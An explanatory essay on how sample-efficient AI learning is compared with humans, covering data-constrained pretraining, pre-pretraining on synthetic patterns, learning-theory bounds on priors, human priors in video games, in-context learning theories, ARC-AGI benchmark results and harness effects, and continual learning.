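Kim and colleagues made their largest data saving in mathematics. They continued training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and an ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving, but some of it comes from better training settings that might have helped the other model too. Smaller batches and repeated passes over the data had already raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens used neither.

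Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that a poorly tuned baseline explained another apparent gain. Earlier work had reported that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, benefit more from repeated text than ordinary models do. Xu and colleagues saw the same advantage when they trained on 100 million tokens with the usual weight decay, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. Heavy weight decay removed the advantage, lowering the losses to 3.48 and 3.42. Hiding some of the input still helped when added to ordinary training with heavy weight decay, giving about the same improvement as 1.3 times as much data.

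Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open contest in learning from limited data. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text, about three quarters as many words as a 12-year-old has heard, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. One track has almost no limit on computing. Its first entry, on 26 February 2026, was a single model with heavy weight decay and a loss of 3.402. An ensemble of eight models reached 3.264 the next day. Later entrants used larger ensembles, trained each new model partly to imitate the previous one, and passed data through some layers several times. By 23 April the record was 3.001.

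On 19 March Q Labs announced that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on the 100 million tokens, had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold saving in data. Saving data this way takes more computing. The first entry took 47 minutes on one machine with eight graphics processors and cost about $12, while the April record took 68 hours on four such machines, or about 350 times as much machine time.

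All these methods work on one document at a time. Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to use the connections between documents as well, with a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. They searched the corpus for pairs of similar documents, then trained a model to write one member of a pair when given the other. They ran this model over the whole corpus and added its output to the training text. Given an article about a coffee harvest, for example, it might produce a farmer's diary or a price report. Writing one document from another is meant to make the model work out what the two have in common, which predicting each one separately does not require.

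Yang and colleagues tested this at a much larger scale than Slowrun's, on models with 3 and 6 billion parameters trained on up to a trillion tokens. It beat repeating the corpus, and on question-answering tests it produced up to about 60% of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much unique text. The last part of an improvement usually takes the most data, so this probably amounts to less than a twelvefold saving in data.

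### Can a model learn from patterns before it sees text?

In pre-pretraining, a model trains briefly on artificial patterns before it trains on text. A computer can generate these patterns without limit. If the model learns skills from them that are also necessary for reading, such as keeping track of something mentioned much earlier, it should need less text.

Hu and colleagues (2025) began training with nested brackets, where the model must keep track of which brackets are still open. A billion-parameter model trained this way ended with about 2% lower perplexity than one that skipped the brackets. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 3 means a perplexity of about 20, roughly equivalent to choosing between 20 equally likely tokens.

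Lee and colleagues (2026) reported larger gains with cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each holding a symbol, with a rule that updates every cell at each step according to its neighbours. Lee's team used small random neural networks as the rules. They ran each one, used a file-compression program to select the more complex results, and turned those grids into sequences of tokens. Each sequence has its own rule, so the model has to work out the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one.

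Training a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 164 million of these tokens before ordinary training lowered its perplexity by 5.7%. In some experiments, models also reached a given loss up to 1.6 times faster. Starting with these patterns worked better than starting with ten times as much ordinary web text. Most of the gain disappeared when Lee and colleagues reset the attention weights, which control how a model combines information from different parts of its input. This fits the idea that the model had learned a general way of using context.

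In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (October 2026), Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues repeated one of Lee's experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and about 9 billion tokens of text, and got a similar gain of 5.4%. They then changed the size of the random numbers that initially represent each token. This alone improved the model without pre-pretraining by 9.0%. The pre-pretrained model improved less, and the two became indistinguishable in performance. The experiment shows that the baseline was weak, but not that training on patterns is useless, because the researchers did not look for the best amount of it under the new setting.

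Their later experiments tested that more directly, and the result depended on whether the computing budget was fixed. Adding the pattern stage to a fixed amount of text helped at 50 and 100 million tokens, even against the best baseline, but not at a billion. When the pattern stage had to share a fixed computing budget with text, it never lowered the loss, whether text was scarce, plentiful or very plentiful. With 100 million tokens of text, another pass over the same text was a better use of computing than any of the artificial patterns. A few scores on other tests rose at the smallest budgets, but on one of those tests an ordinary-text control improved by a similar amount.

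Earlier studies that compared the patterns with ordinary web text probably favoured the patterns. They treated the web text as a separate first stage and restarted the optimiser, the part of the training program that adjusts the weights, before the main stage. Stern and colleagues found that this restart made the text-only model worse.

The models also began to forget, getting worse at predicting the patterns as soon as training on ordinary text started. Stern and colleagues argue that the models lost useful habits as well as the patterns themselves. Their evidence is that models trained first on computer code also got worse at code, even though it shares most of its tokens with ordinary text. This makes some loss of useful habits likely, though it doesn't show that all of them disappear. Mixing the patterns into the whole of training prevented the forgetting but did not clearly improve the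 models' predictions of text.

The dispute is still unresolved for very small corpora. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, Stern's compute budget for the 100-million-token test allowed only about two to four passes over the text, and repetition still works well in that range. Slowrun entrants use far more compute on the same amount of text, and patterns might help once further passes no longer do. There is now little reason to expect a gain for large corpora, since Stern's biggest test, which used 50 billion tokens, showed none.

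### How much of the gap is left

The largest demonstrated saving on general text is Slowrun's factor of ten. If it held for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the ratio to a 12-year-old's words would fall from about 112,000 to about 11,000. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that such savings stay constant as the corpus grows, but they tested at most 1.6 billion tokens, and 15 trillion is over 9,000 times more. If the 17.5-fold saving on mathematics applied to all text, the ratio would be about 6,400. Multiplying Slowrun's factor by the factor of 8.5 for unlimited model size would reduce the ratio to about 1,300, but that counts some of the benefit of size twice, since Slowrun's ensembles already have 180 parameters for every token of text.

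## What a learner knows before it starts

Part of the remaining gap may come from the priors people start with, and learning theory gives a way to calculate how much data a prior can save.

### How much data a prior saves

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, use the example of predicting from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. A hypothesis is one candidate rule, such as "soft orange papayas are tasty". The learner considers a fixed set of rules and picks any rule that fits every papaya tasted so far. The number of papayas is large enough if

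m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here m is the number of examples, H is the set of hypotheses and |H| is how many it contains. The learner will accept an error rate of up to ε on new papayas, and δ is the acceptable risk that an unrepresentative sample leads to a worse rule than that. The proof is short:

1. A rule with an error rate above ε fits one random example with a probability of at most 1 − ε. It fits m independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm).
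2. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits every example is at most |H|e^(−εm).
3. Requiring this chance to be no more than δ, and solving for m, gives the bound.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a learner choosing among 2^30 hypotheses (about a billion) needs about 240 examples for the guarantee. A learner that already knows enough to consider only 2^5 (32) hypotheses needs about 65 examples. Halving the number of hypotheses saves about seven examples.

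The saving is much larger if the alternative is to consider every possible rule. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* considers a case with 30 yes-or-no features, an allowed error rate of 5% and a 1% risk of exceeding it. If a rule can only require a feature, forbid it or ignore it, there are 206 trillion rules, and 752 examples are enough. If any rule is possible, the bound rises to 14.9 billion examples, which is 14 times the number of different cases that exist. A learner with no preference among rules can't predict a case it has never seen, because for every rule that fits the data and gives "yes", another fits equally well and gives "no".

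The bound assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same source as the cases the learner will face later. It also assumes that one rule in H is perfect. If the right rule isn't among the 32, tasting more papayas won't help. A version that doesn't assume a perfect rule has 2ε² in place of ε, which raises the 240 examples to about 1,190, but it guarantees only that the error rate on new cases is at most ε above the rate on the training examples.

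Large language models don't meet these conditions, since neighbouring words in a text are not independent and no model predicts every next word correctly. Counting hypotheses also greatly overestimates how much data they need. If each of Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters is stored in 16 bits, the network has 2^(1.12 trillion) possible settings, and the original bound comes to 7.8 trillion examples. Chinchilla learned well from 1.4 trillion tokens. The bound gives a number of examples that is always enough, but a learner may need far fewer.

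Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends an old alternative that replaces the number of hypotheses with a prior probability P(h) for each one. For error rates between 0 and 1 and n examples, it is

error on new cases ≤ error on training examples + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If all 2^30 rules are equally probable, this again gives 1,190 examples. If the learner instead gives the right rule a probability of 1/32 and divides the rest among the other billion, 323 examples are enough for that rule, even though the learner hasn't ruled any of the others out. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias. In one of his demonstrations, a flexible curve with a penalty on its more complicated terms did at least as well as both a simple curve and an unpenalised flexible one, whatever the amount of data.

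A natural prior for neural networks favours those that compress into a small file, regardless of how many parameters they have. Using generalization bounds based on compressed size, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) obtained informative guarantees for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Large networks therefore do have a prior, but it is a very general preference for simple solutions and doesn't include anything as specific as the fact that keys open doors.

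### What people bring to an unfamiliar game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much such specific knowledge helps. They built a game in which a figure climbs ladders and crosses platforms, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and reaches a door. They told players only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly. The researchers then changed the pictures to remove one kind of cue at a time, keeping the layout and the shortest route the same, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

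| Change to the game | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need alternating left and right key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background patterns hide where the player can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for the enemy | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Background patterns, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
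| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks everywhere else | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues about objects removed together | over 20 | 40 |

Turning the whole game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about 3 minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. The most general assumptions mattered most. Players coped fairly well when they couldn't identify an object, but did much worse when they couldn't tell an object was there, or couldn't assume that objects that look alike behave alike. Players also used the pictures to work out what to do. Nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks.

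In the hardest version, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The average time of 20 minutes may therefore understate the difficulty.

Most of these changes hardly affected a reinforcement learning agent. The full game was too hard for it, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller one, which people finished in under a minute with about 3,000 key presses. The agent needed about 4 million. Removing the cues about meaning, objects or places to walk made no significant difference to the agent, but it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers put this down to a prior built into its convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the image and so responds the same way to things that look alike.

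These results explain only part of the human advantage. Removing all the object cues slowed people by a factor of about 11, whereas the agent needed over 1,300 times as many key presses as people did on the small game. The two factors come from different games, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the difference between them is large.

Some of the remainder could come from priors that people still had in the hardest version. They could still rely on things falling down and the left key moving the figure left, and they knew that games have goals and that moving up and to the right usually means progress. The LessWrong post on sample efficiency adds basic vision, navigation, and expectations about cause and effect. Dubey and colleagues made another version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, which they found extremely hard to finish even though they had played an earlier version hundreds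 of times. They didn't time new players on it, so nobody knows how quickly a person without these priors would learn.

Priors can also mislead. In a simple game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards, 30 people all went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Where human priors come from

In the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge, the most basic of these priors, about other agents as well as objects, are inborn and form the foundation for later learning. In the studies that Dubey and colleagues cite, two-month-old babies already expected objects to move as connected wholes with clear boundaries. Babies grouped things by similarity at three to five months and could quickly recognize particular objects at 18 to 24 months. The cues in the game ranked in roughly this order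 of importance. The match is suggestive, but it depends on the ranking of a few cues in a single game.

By two months, infants have spent hundreds of hours looking at the world, so they might have learned to expect objects to be solid and connected. V-JEPA, a model that Meta trained to predict video, acquired some expectations of this kind without having them built in. Animals give clearer evidence that some knowledge is inborn. Zador (2019) notes in *A critique of pure learning* that monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer faces when they first see them. Young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own.

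Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, and that evolution is a slow form of learning. In this view, an outer loop of natural selection shapes the brain over many generations, and an inner loop of learning adjusts it during one lifetime. Training a network from random weights has to do the work of both loops, so comparing its training data with the data from one childhood leaves out the experience of the child's ancestors.

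The usual reply is that the genome is too small. It has about 3 billion base pairs with four possible values (two bits) each, so it can hold about 750 megabytes. (Patel gives 3 gigabytes in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, which doesn't change the argument.) Zador estimates that a full list of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, because picking out one target among 100 billion neurons takes 37 bits. That is about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. A model with 5 trillion 16-bit parameters would be about 13,000 times too big.

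The genome is therefore too small for evolution to have passed on anything like the weights of a trained network. Evolution could still have passed on very useful priors, because even a short prior can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. The restriction in the example with 30 features fits in one sentence, and it reduced the number of examples from 14.9 billion to 752.

Patel's other objection is harder to answer. If pretraining only supplies what evolution gave humans, a pretrained model should learn its next skill with as little training as an educated adult. An adult doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, yet AI companies hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill they add. Some of that work may go into making a skill reliable, but evolution doesn't seem to explain the rest.

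### What could fit in a genome

Zador's candidate is a set of rules for wiring the brain. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a network of any size. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether compact rules could store useful abilities. They gave each neuron in a large artificial network a binary label and trained a small "genome" network to predict the connection strength between any two neurons from their labels. They alternated between training the large network on its task and training the small one to reproduce the large one's weights.

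For handwritten digits, a genome of about 2,000 parameters generated a network of 600,000 that recognised 94% of digits before any further training. An ordinary network reached about 98% after training. But the head start did not make the networks learn faster. In a test on colour photographs, a generated network started at 76% instead of 10%, then improved at the same rate as a randomly initialised network that had reached 76% through training. A genome trained on digits even slowed learning slightly when the network had to recognise clothes instead.

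The genome helped a simulated cheetah adapt to stronger gravity. Networks trained in the ordinary way had learned tricks, such as sliding along upside down, that failed under stronger gravity, while the compressed networks had learned to run normally. Shuvaev and colleagues have good evidence that compact rules can encode abilities, but much less evidence that such rules help a network learn quickly. Their method also writes what a network has learned back into its genome, which biological evolution can't do.

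A genome could also specify a better learning rule, the procedure that changes the connections. Artificial networks use backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. According to the LessWrong post, the brain almost certainly uses a different rule, but probably not a much better one. Researchers designed the known biological alternatives to cope with slow, noisy and local signals, and these methods don't match backpropagation on large AI tasks. That is a good reason not to expect much from them, though the brain's actual rule could be one nobody has thought of.

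Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who runs Convergent Research, prefers a third explanation. He told Patel in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that he suspects evolution put much of its complexity into inborn rewards and other training signals, which switch on in different brain areas at different ages. Language models mostly train on one simple signal, the error in predicting the next token.

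Sutskever told Patel that he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes high-level desires. Marblestone, drawing on Byrnes, answers that the brain has a steering part with inborn responses and a learning part that builds a world model. The steering part might respond to anything small, dark and fast with a flinch. The learning part then learns to predict the flinch from everything else it knows, until the word "spider" alone can cause alarm. The genome only has to specify a crude detector and a reflex, and learning extends them to situations no ancestor met. Patel compares each reward to a line of computer code, and a thousand such lines would take up very little space.

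Marblestone's main evidence is that surveys of the mouse brain have found many more kinds of cell in the steering regions than in the cortex. This would make sense if the genome had to specify the wiring of many separate reflexes, but researchers don't yet know what most of these cells do. Marblestone doesn't claim to know how the brain learns from so little data.

There is better evidence that curiosity, a simple inborn reward, would help. The LessWrong post points out that Agent57, a DeepMind system with a reward for novelty, beat the standard human score on every game in a set of 57 Atari games. Dubey and colleagues' agent also had a curiosity reward, and a standard method without one came nowhere near finishing the small game in 10 million steps. The curious agent reached the goal, but it needed 4 million key presses, far more than a person would.

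According to the LessWrong post, Byrnes also doubts that rewards explain much of the gap, even though he developed the theory of the steering part. He attributes the gap mainly to an undiscovered kind of model-based RL, in which an agent plans or practises inside its world model. If he is right, copying human rewards into today's systems would change what they try to do more than how much data they need.

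### Installing a prior through practice

Developers can write a prior into a system by hand. Agents with a built-in theory of objects, for example, have learned some Atari-style games nearly as efficiently as people. Developers can also give a model a prior through meta-learning, in which it practises on many small tasks with different rules until it becomes good at working out new ones. The practice acts as an outer loop, like evolution, and each new task is like a short lifetime.

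Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni used meta-learning in 2023 to answer a criticism of neural networks. In the 1980s Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that standard networks might never be capable of systematic generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, anyone who knows what "twice" means and then learns a new verb can immediately do the new action twice.

Scientific American's *New Training Method Helps AI Generalize like People Do* describes how Lake and Baroni took a small transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, that had never trained on ordinary text, and had it practise translating nonsense phrases into coloured dots from a handful of examples. If "dax" is a red dot and "fep" triples whatever comes before it, "dax fep" is three red dots. On new phrases, 25 people got about 81% right, GPT-4 got 58%, and the small network got up to 100%.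 When the researchers also trained the network on people's answers, it made the same kinds of mistake at the same rate, such as assuming that each word stands for exactly one dot.

The network needed no new architecture, so the experiment is strong evidence against the claim that standard networks can't generalise in this way. The GPT-4 score is now only of historical interest. But the prior was narrow. Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who was not involved, pointed out that the method doesn't cover kinds of generalisation the network hasn't practised, and the network failed on longer sequences and on words it had not been introduced to. A child's expectation that objects are solid is useful in far more situations. To give a model such broad priors, developers would need similarly varied practice tasks, and their most varied collection is probably the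 text they already use for pretraining.

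## How quickly a trained model learns an unfamiliar task

Once developers have paid for pretraining, the finished model can learn some new tasks from very few examples. If a user types "3 plim 7, 5 plim 11, 10 plim", a good model will continue with 21, because each second number is one more than twice the first. In a transformer, this in-context learning works as follows:

1. The program splits the input into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers, its activations.
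2. An attention layer uses its fixed weights to compute three more lists from each token's activations: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the latest token with the keys of the tokens before it. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value the layer adds to the latest token's activations.
3. A small feed-forward network then processes each token's activations separately.
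4. The model repeats the last two steps through many layers. The activations at the end of the input then determine the probabilities for the next token.

By the last layer, the activations at the end of the input contain information from both earlier examples, so the model's prediction differs from the one it would make given "10 plim" alone. In a new conversation, the model has no record of what "plim" meant.

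### Does attention imitate gradient descent?

These steps don't explain why the result should amount to learning a rule. One proposal, from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, is that attention imitates gradient descent, the procedure that reduces a model's error in training by adjusting its weights. Their simplest case is a rule of the form y = Wx. If a learner starts with W = 0 and takes one gradient step on N example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), its prediction for a new input x is

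ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

where η sets the size of the step. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and η = 0.4, the prediction is 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6, which is correct for the rule "double it". An attention layer can compute the same sum by using each xᵢ as a key, each yᵢ as a value and x as the query. The match is exact only if the layer omits softmax, the step that normally turns the matches into positive shares adding up to one.

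Von Oswald's team trained a single layer of this kind on random problems of the same form, and its predictions were almost identical to those made after one step of gradient descent. They expected this to explain only part of what happens in full-sized transformers.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the experiment shows what a transformer can do after training only on such problems, not what a language model does after training on ordinary text. They also calculate that at the size of Meta's LLaMa, the hand-built solution would need key and query weights that are more than 99.99% zeros, while the real weights have far fewer. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because von Oswald and colleagues require only the product of the key and query weights to have the right form.

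Shen's team has other, stronger evidence that in-context learning works differently from gradient descent. Gradient descent on a batch averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. But when the team gave LLaMa eight news classification examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities changed. The two methods also changed the model's outputs in different ways across several datasets.

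*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that even for a task as simple as linear regression, transformers learn a method other than gradient descent, one that also uses the curvature of the error.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved something more general. Let a be the output of an attention layer without the examples, a′ its output with them, and W the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network that follows. Adding the examples then has exactly the same effect as leaving them out and changing W by

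ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

since (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. The computer never makes this change, but the output is the same as if it had. The equation holds for any input and any weights, including random ones, so it can't explain why a trained model finds the rule and an untrained one doesn't.

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes another theory, in which the model uses the examples to infer which of the tasks implicit in its training text it is facing. If this is mostly what happens, a model should learn tasks quickly when they resemble something in its training and do poorly on others. Researchers therefore need to test models on tasks as unfamiliar as possible.

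### From puzzles to unexplained games

The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI series, which Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle in version 1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid, which takes a person about 30 seconds. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations.

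OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public puzzles, largely solved version 1 in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. *ARC-AGI-3* credits the advance to reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This fits the account of attention above, since each step becomes part of the model's input and later steps can draw on it.

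Each puzzle in version 2, released in March 2025, combines several rules and takes people about five minutes. ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model had reached 37.6% by December. Version 2 was largely solved in February 2026, when Google announced a score of 84.6% for *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. The official human score of 100% means that each puzzle was solved by at least two people. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* argues that models should instead be compared with a human score of about 53%.

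High scores on these versions of ARC may partly reflect training on similar puzzles rather than quick learning. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, the model used the right colour for each number in the puzzles without being told the code, so its training probably included many ARC puzzles. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles for models to practise on.

Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, showed that version 1 of ARC, a test designed to measure general intelligence, requires little general ability. They treated each puzzle as a task of turning one image into another. Their small vision networks, which had trained only on ARC puzzles and without any language, solved about 60% after training briefly on each new puzzle's examples. A prior suited to images was therefore enough to solve most of the test.

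Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 short games. The instructions tell a model that it is playing a game and should win, but don't explain how. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what completes a level. The designers avoided words, numbers and recognisable pictures, and checked that a million random moves would not solve any level after the first.

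The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco, who had 90 minutes each and saw every game for the first time. About ten people played each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished it. Difficulty varied a lot. Among the public games listed in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who played another did.

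### What the score measures

A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it took compared with a human baseline:

score = (human actions / model's actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on a level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. To save money, ARC Prize stops official runs at five times the baseline, so in practice the lowest score for a completed level is 4%.

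At launch, the baseline was the number of actions the second-best human player took on each level. Critics objected that this overstated human performance, and that squaring the ratio of baseline actions to actions taken made a slow but successful model look almost as bad as one that had learned nothing. Someone who finished 60% of the levels, taking 1.5 times as many actions as the baseline on each, would score only about 27% if all levels counted equally.

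ARC Prize soon changed the baseline from the second-best player's result to the median player's, because one lucky early choice could decide the second-best result. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that excellent play on other levels could offset one poor level. According to ARC Prize, the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point. It kept the squared formula because, without squaring, a model that needed twice as many actions as a person would still score 50%.

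The median includes only people who completed the level, so it is still higher than the typical tester's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A model's score of 1% doesn't mean it learned a hundredth as much as a typical person. The objection matters much less for scores near 100%, which a model can get only by finishing nearly everything efficiently.

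### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

The best score by a frontier model at launch in March was 0.37% under the original baseline, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and 0.50% under the new one. The table shows later scores. The last column gives the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember.

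| 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider's own memory handling |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Probably provider's own |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Probably provider's own |
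| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Probably provider's own |

The November entries are uncertain because ARC Prize lists them beside a 99.95% score for GPT-6, which matches Astra's result with OpenAI's memory handling rather than with the standard harness.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's memory handling, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The ARC Prize Foundation had expected that models able to finish the games would still need far more exploration than people.

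Astra kept notes in a shorthand it devised for each game. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", meaning that it should lengthen the mechanism in colour 8 to three units, pull back the one in colour 10 to two, and then shorten the first to one. Other notes recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote a program to navigate a maze game, then added programs for fighting guards and predicting their patrols.

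These results show that a trained model can learn an unfamiliar game from as little practice as a person, at least in this format. But Astra's near-perfect run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

Smaller models have not caught up. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 96.5% on version 1 but only 2.55% on version 3. The harness may explain part of this difference, but skill at the static puzzles doesn't guarantee success at the games.

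The companies could have trained their models on similar games, as they probably did with the earlier puzzles. ARC Prize keeps 110 of the games private and made them deliberately different from the 25 public ones, but it can't inspect what a company used for training. If the companies did train on similar games, we can't tell from the scores alone whether the models learned general habits of exploration, which would also help elsewhere, or only habits that suit this kind of game.

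The Foundation also points out that the games are much simpler than the real world. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. They also have fixed goals, whereas someone starting a business has to choose a goal and may never find out whether another would have worked better.

### Why the harness matters so much

After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, OpenAI investigated and found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells and takes up about as many characters, so the record held only about 42 frames.

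OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory handling and its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness.

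This happens because a model learning in context holds what it has found out about the game only in its input and activations, so a harness that deletes part of the input deletes part of what the model has learned. A person playing the same games remembers earlier moves without writing them down, so the provider's settings allow a closer comparison with people. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, where it must decide for itself what to write down, but now reports both scores.

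The scores need careful comparison for the same reason. Many reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW did so too and gives the like-for-like figure as 62.7%. Even that comparison is imperfect if it goes back to March. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation later reworded the standard instructions to invite models to carry notes forward, and did not retest the six earlier models because of the cost.

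Some harnesses do more than preserve memory. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another game that the harness's designers had not seen. Much of the ability in the first game must therefore have come from the designers. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet for this reason excludes harnesses that were built for the test or contain knowledge of it, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. OpenAI's two settings meet that condition.

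### Keeping what a model learns

A person who works out a game will probably still remember it days later. Working one out in context doesn't change a model's weights, so the model starts the next conversation without what it learned unless someone has saved its notes or trained it on what it found. Saved notes are often enough for a fact or a short procedure, but they take up space in the input every time they are used, and a skill that takes months to acquire may be hard to write down.

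The alternative is to change the weights while the model is in use. In test-time training, a program briefly trains the model on a task before the model answers. For an ARC puzzle, the program can make more examples by rotating the grids or swapping colours, then train the model to predict one example from the others. This method scored 53.5% on version 1 in the 2024 contest. The 2025 winners, a team from Nvidia, combined it with artificial puzzles and scored 24% on version 2 using a model with only 4 billion parameters. Test-time training helps a small model learn more from a few examples, but the program usually resets the weights before the next puzzle, so the model does not keep what it learned.

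Continual learning is the harder problem of repeatedly adding new knowledge without losing earlier knowledge. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to teach a model to write its own training material from a passage of text, and then fine-tuned it on that material. Without seeing the passage again, the model answered 47.0% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as the model was fine-tuned on more passages, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually fell.

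Forgetting happens because new training changes weights that older knowledge also depends on. Jessy Lin, Luke Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. Their model contains a large table of memory entries and uses only a few of them for any one input. Training on a new fact changes only the entries that are much more active for that fact than for ordinary text. Learning a set of new facts this way lowered the model's score on a separate set of questions by 11%, compared with 89% when fine-tuning all the weights and 71% when using a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model.

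*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reported much worse results for facts with a simpler method, which updated the weights as the model read a document. This reduced the loss over the document by 5 to 20% in models with standard attention, but by under 1% in models that already carry a running summary of what they have read. On eight tests of knowledge and long documents, the models retrieved nothing from the updated weights. Attempts to write facts into the weights with the same method taught the model the format of the facts and damaged its reasoning, even when the updates were small.

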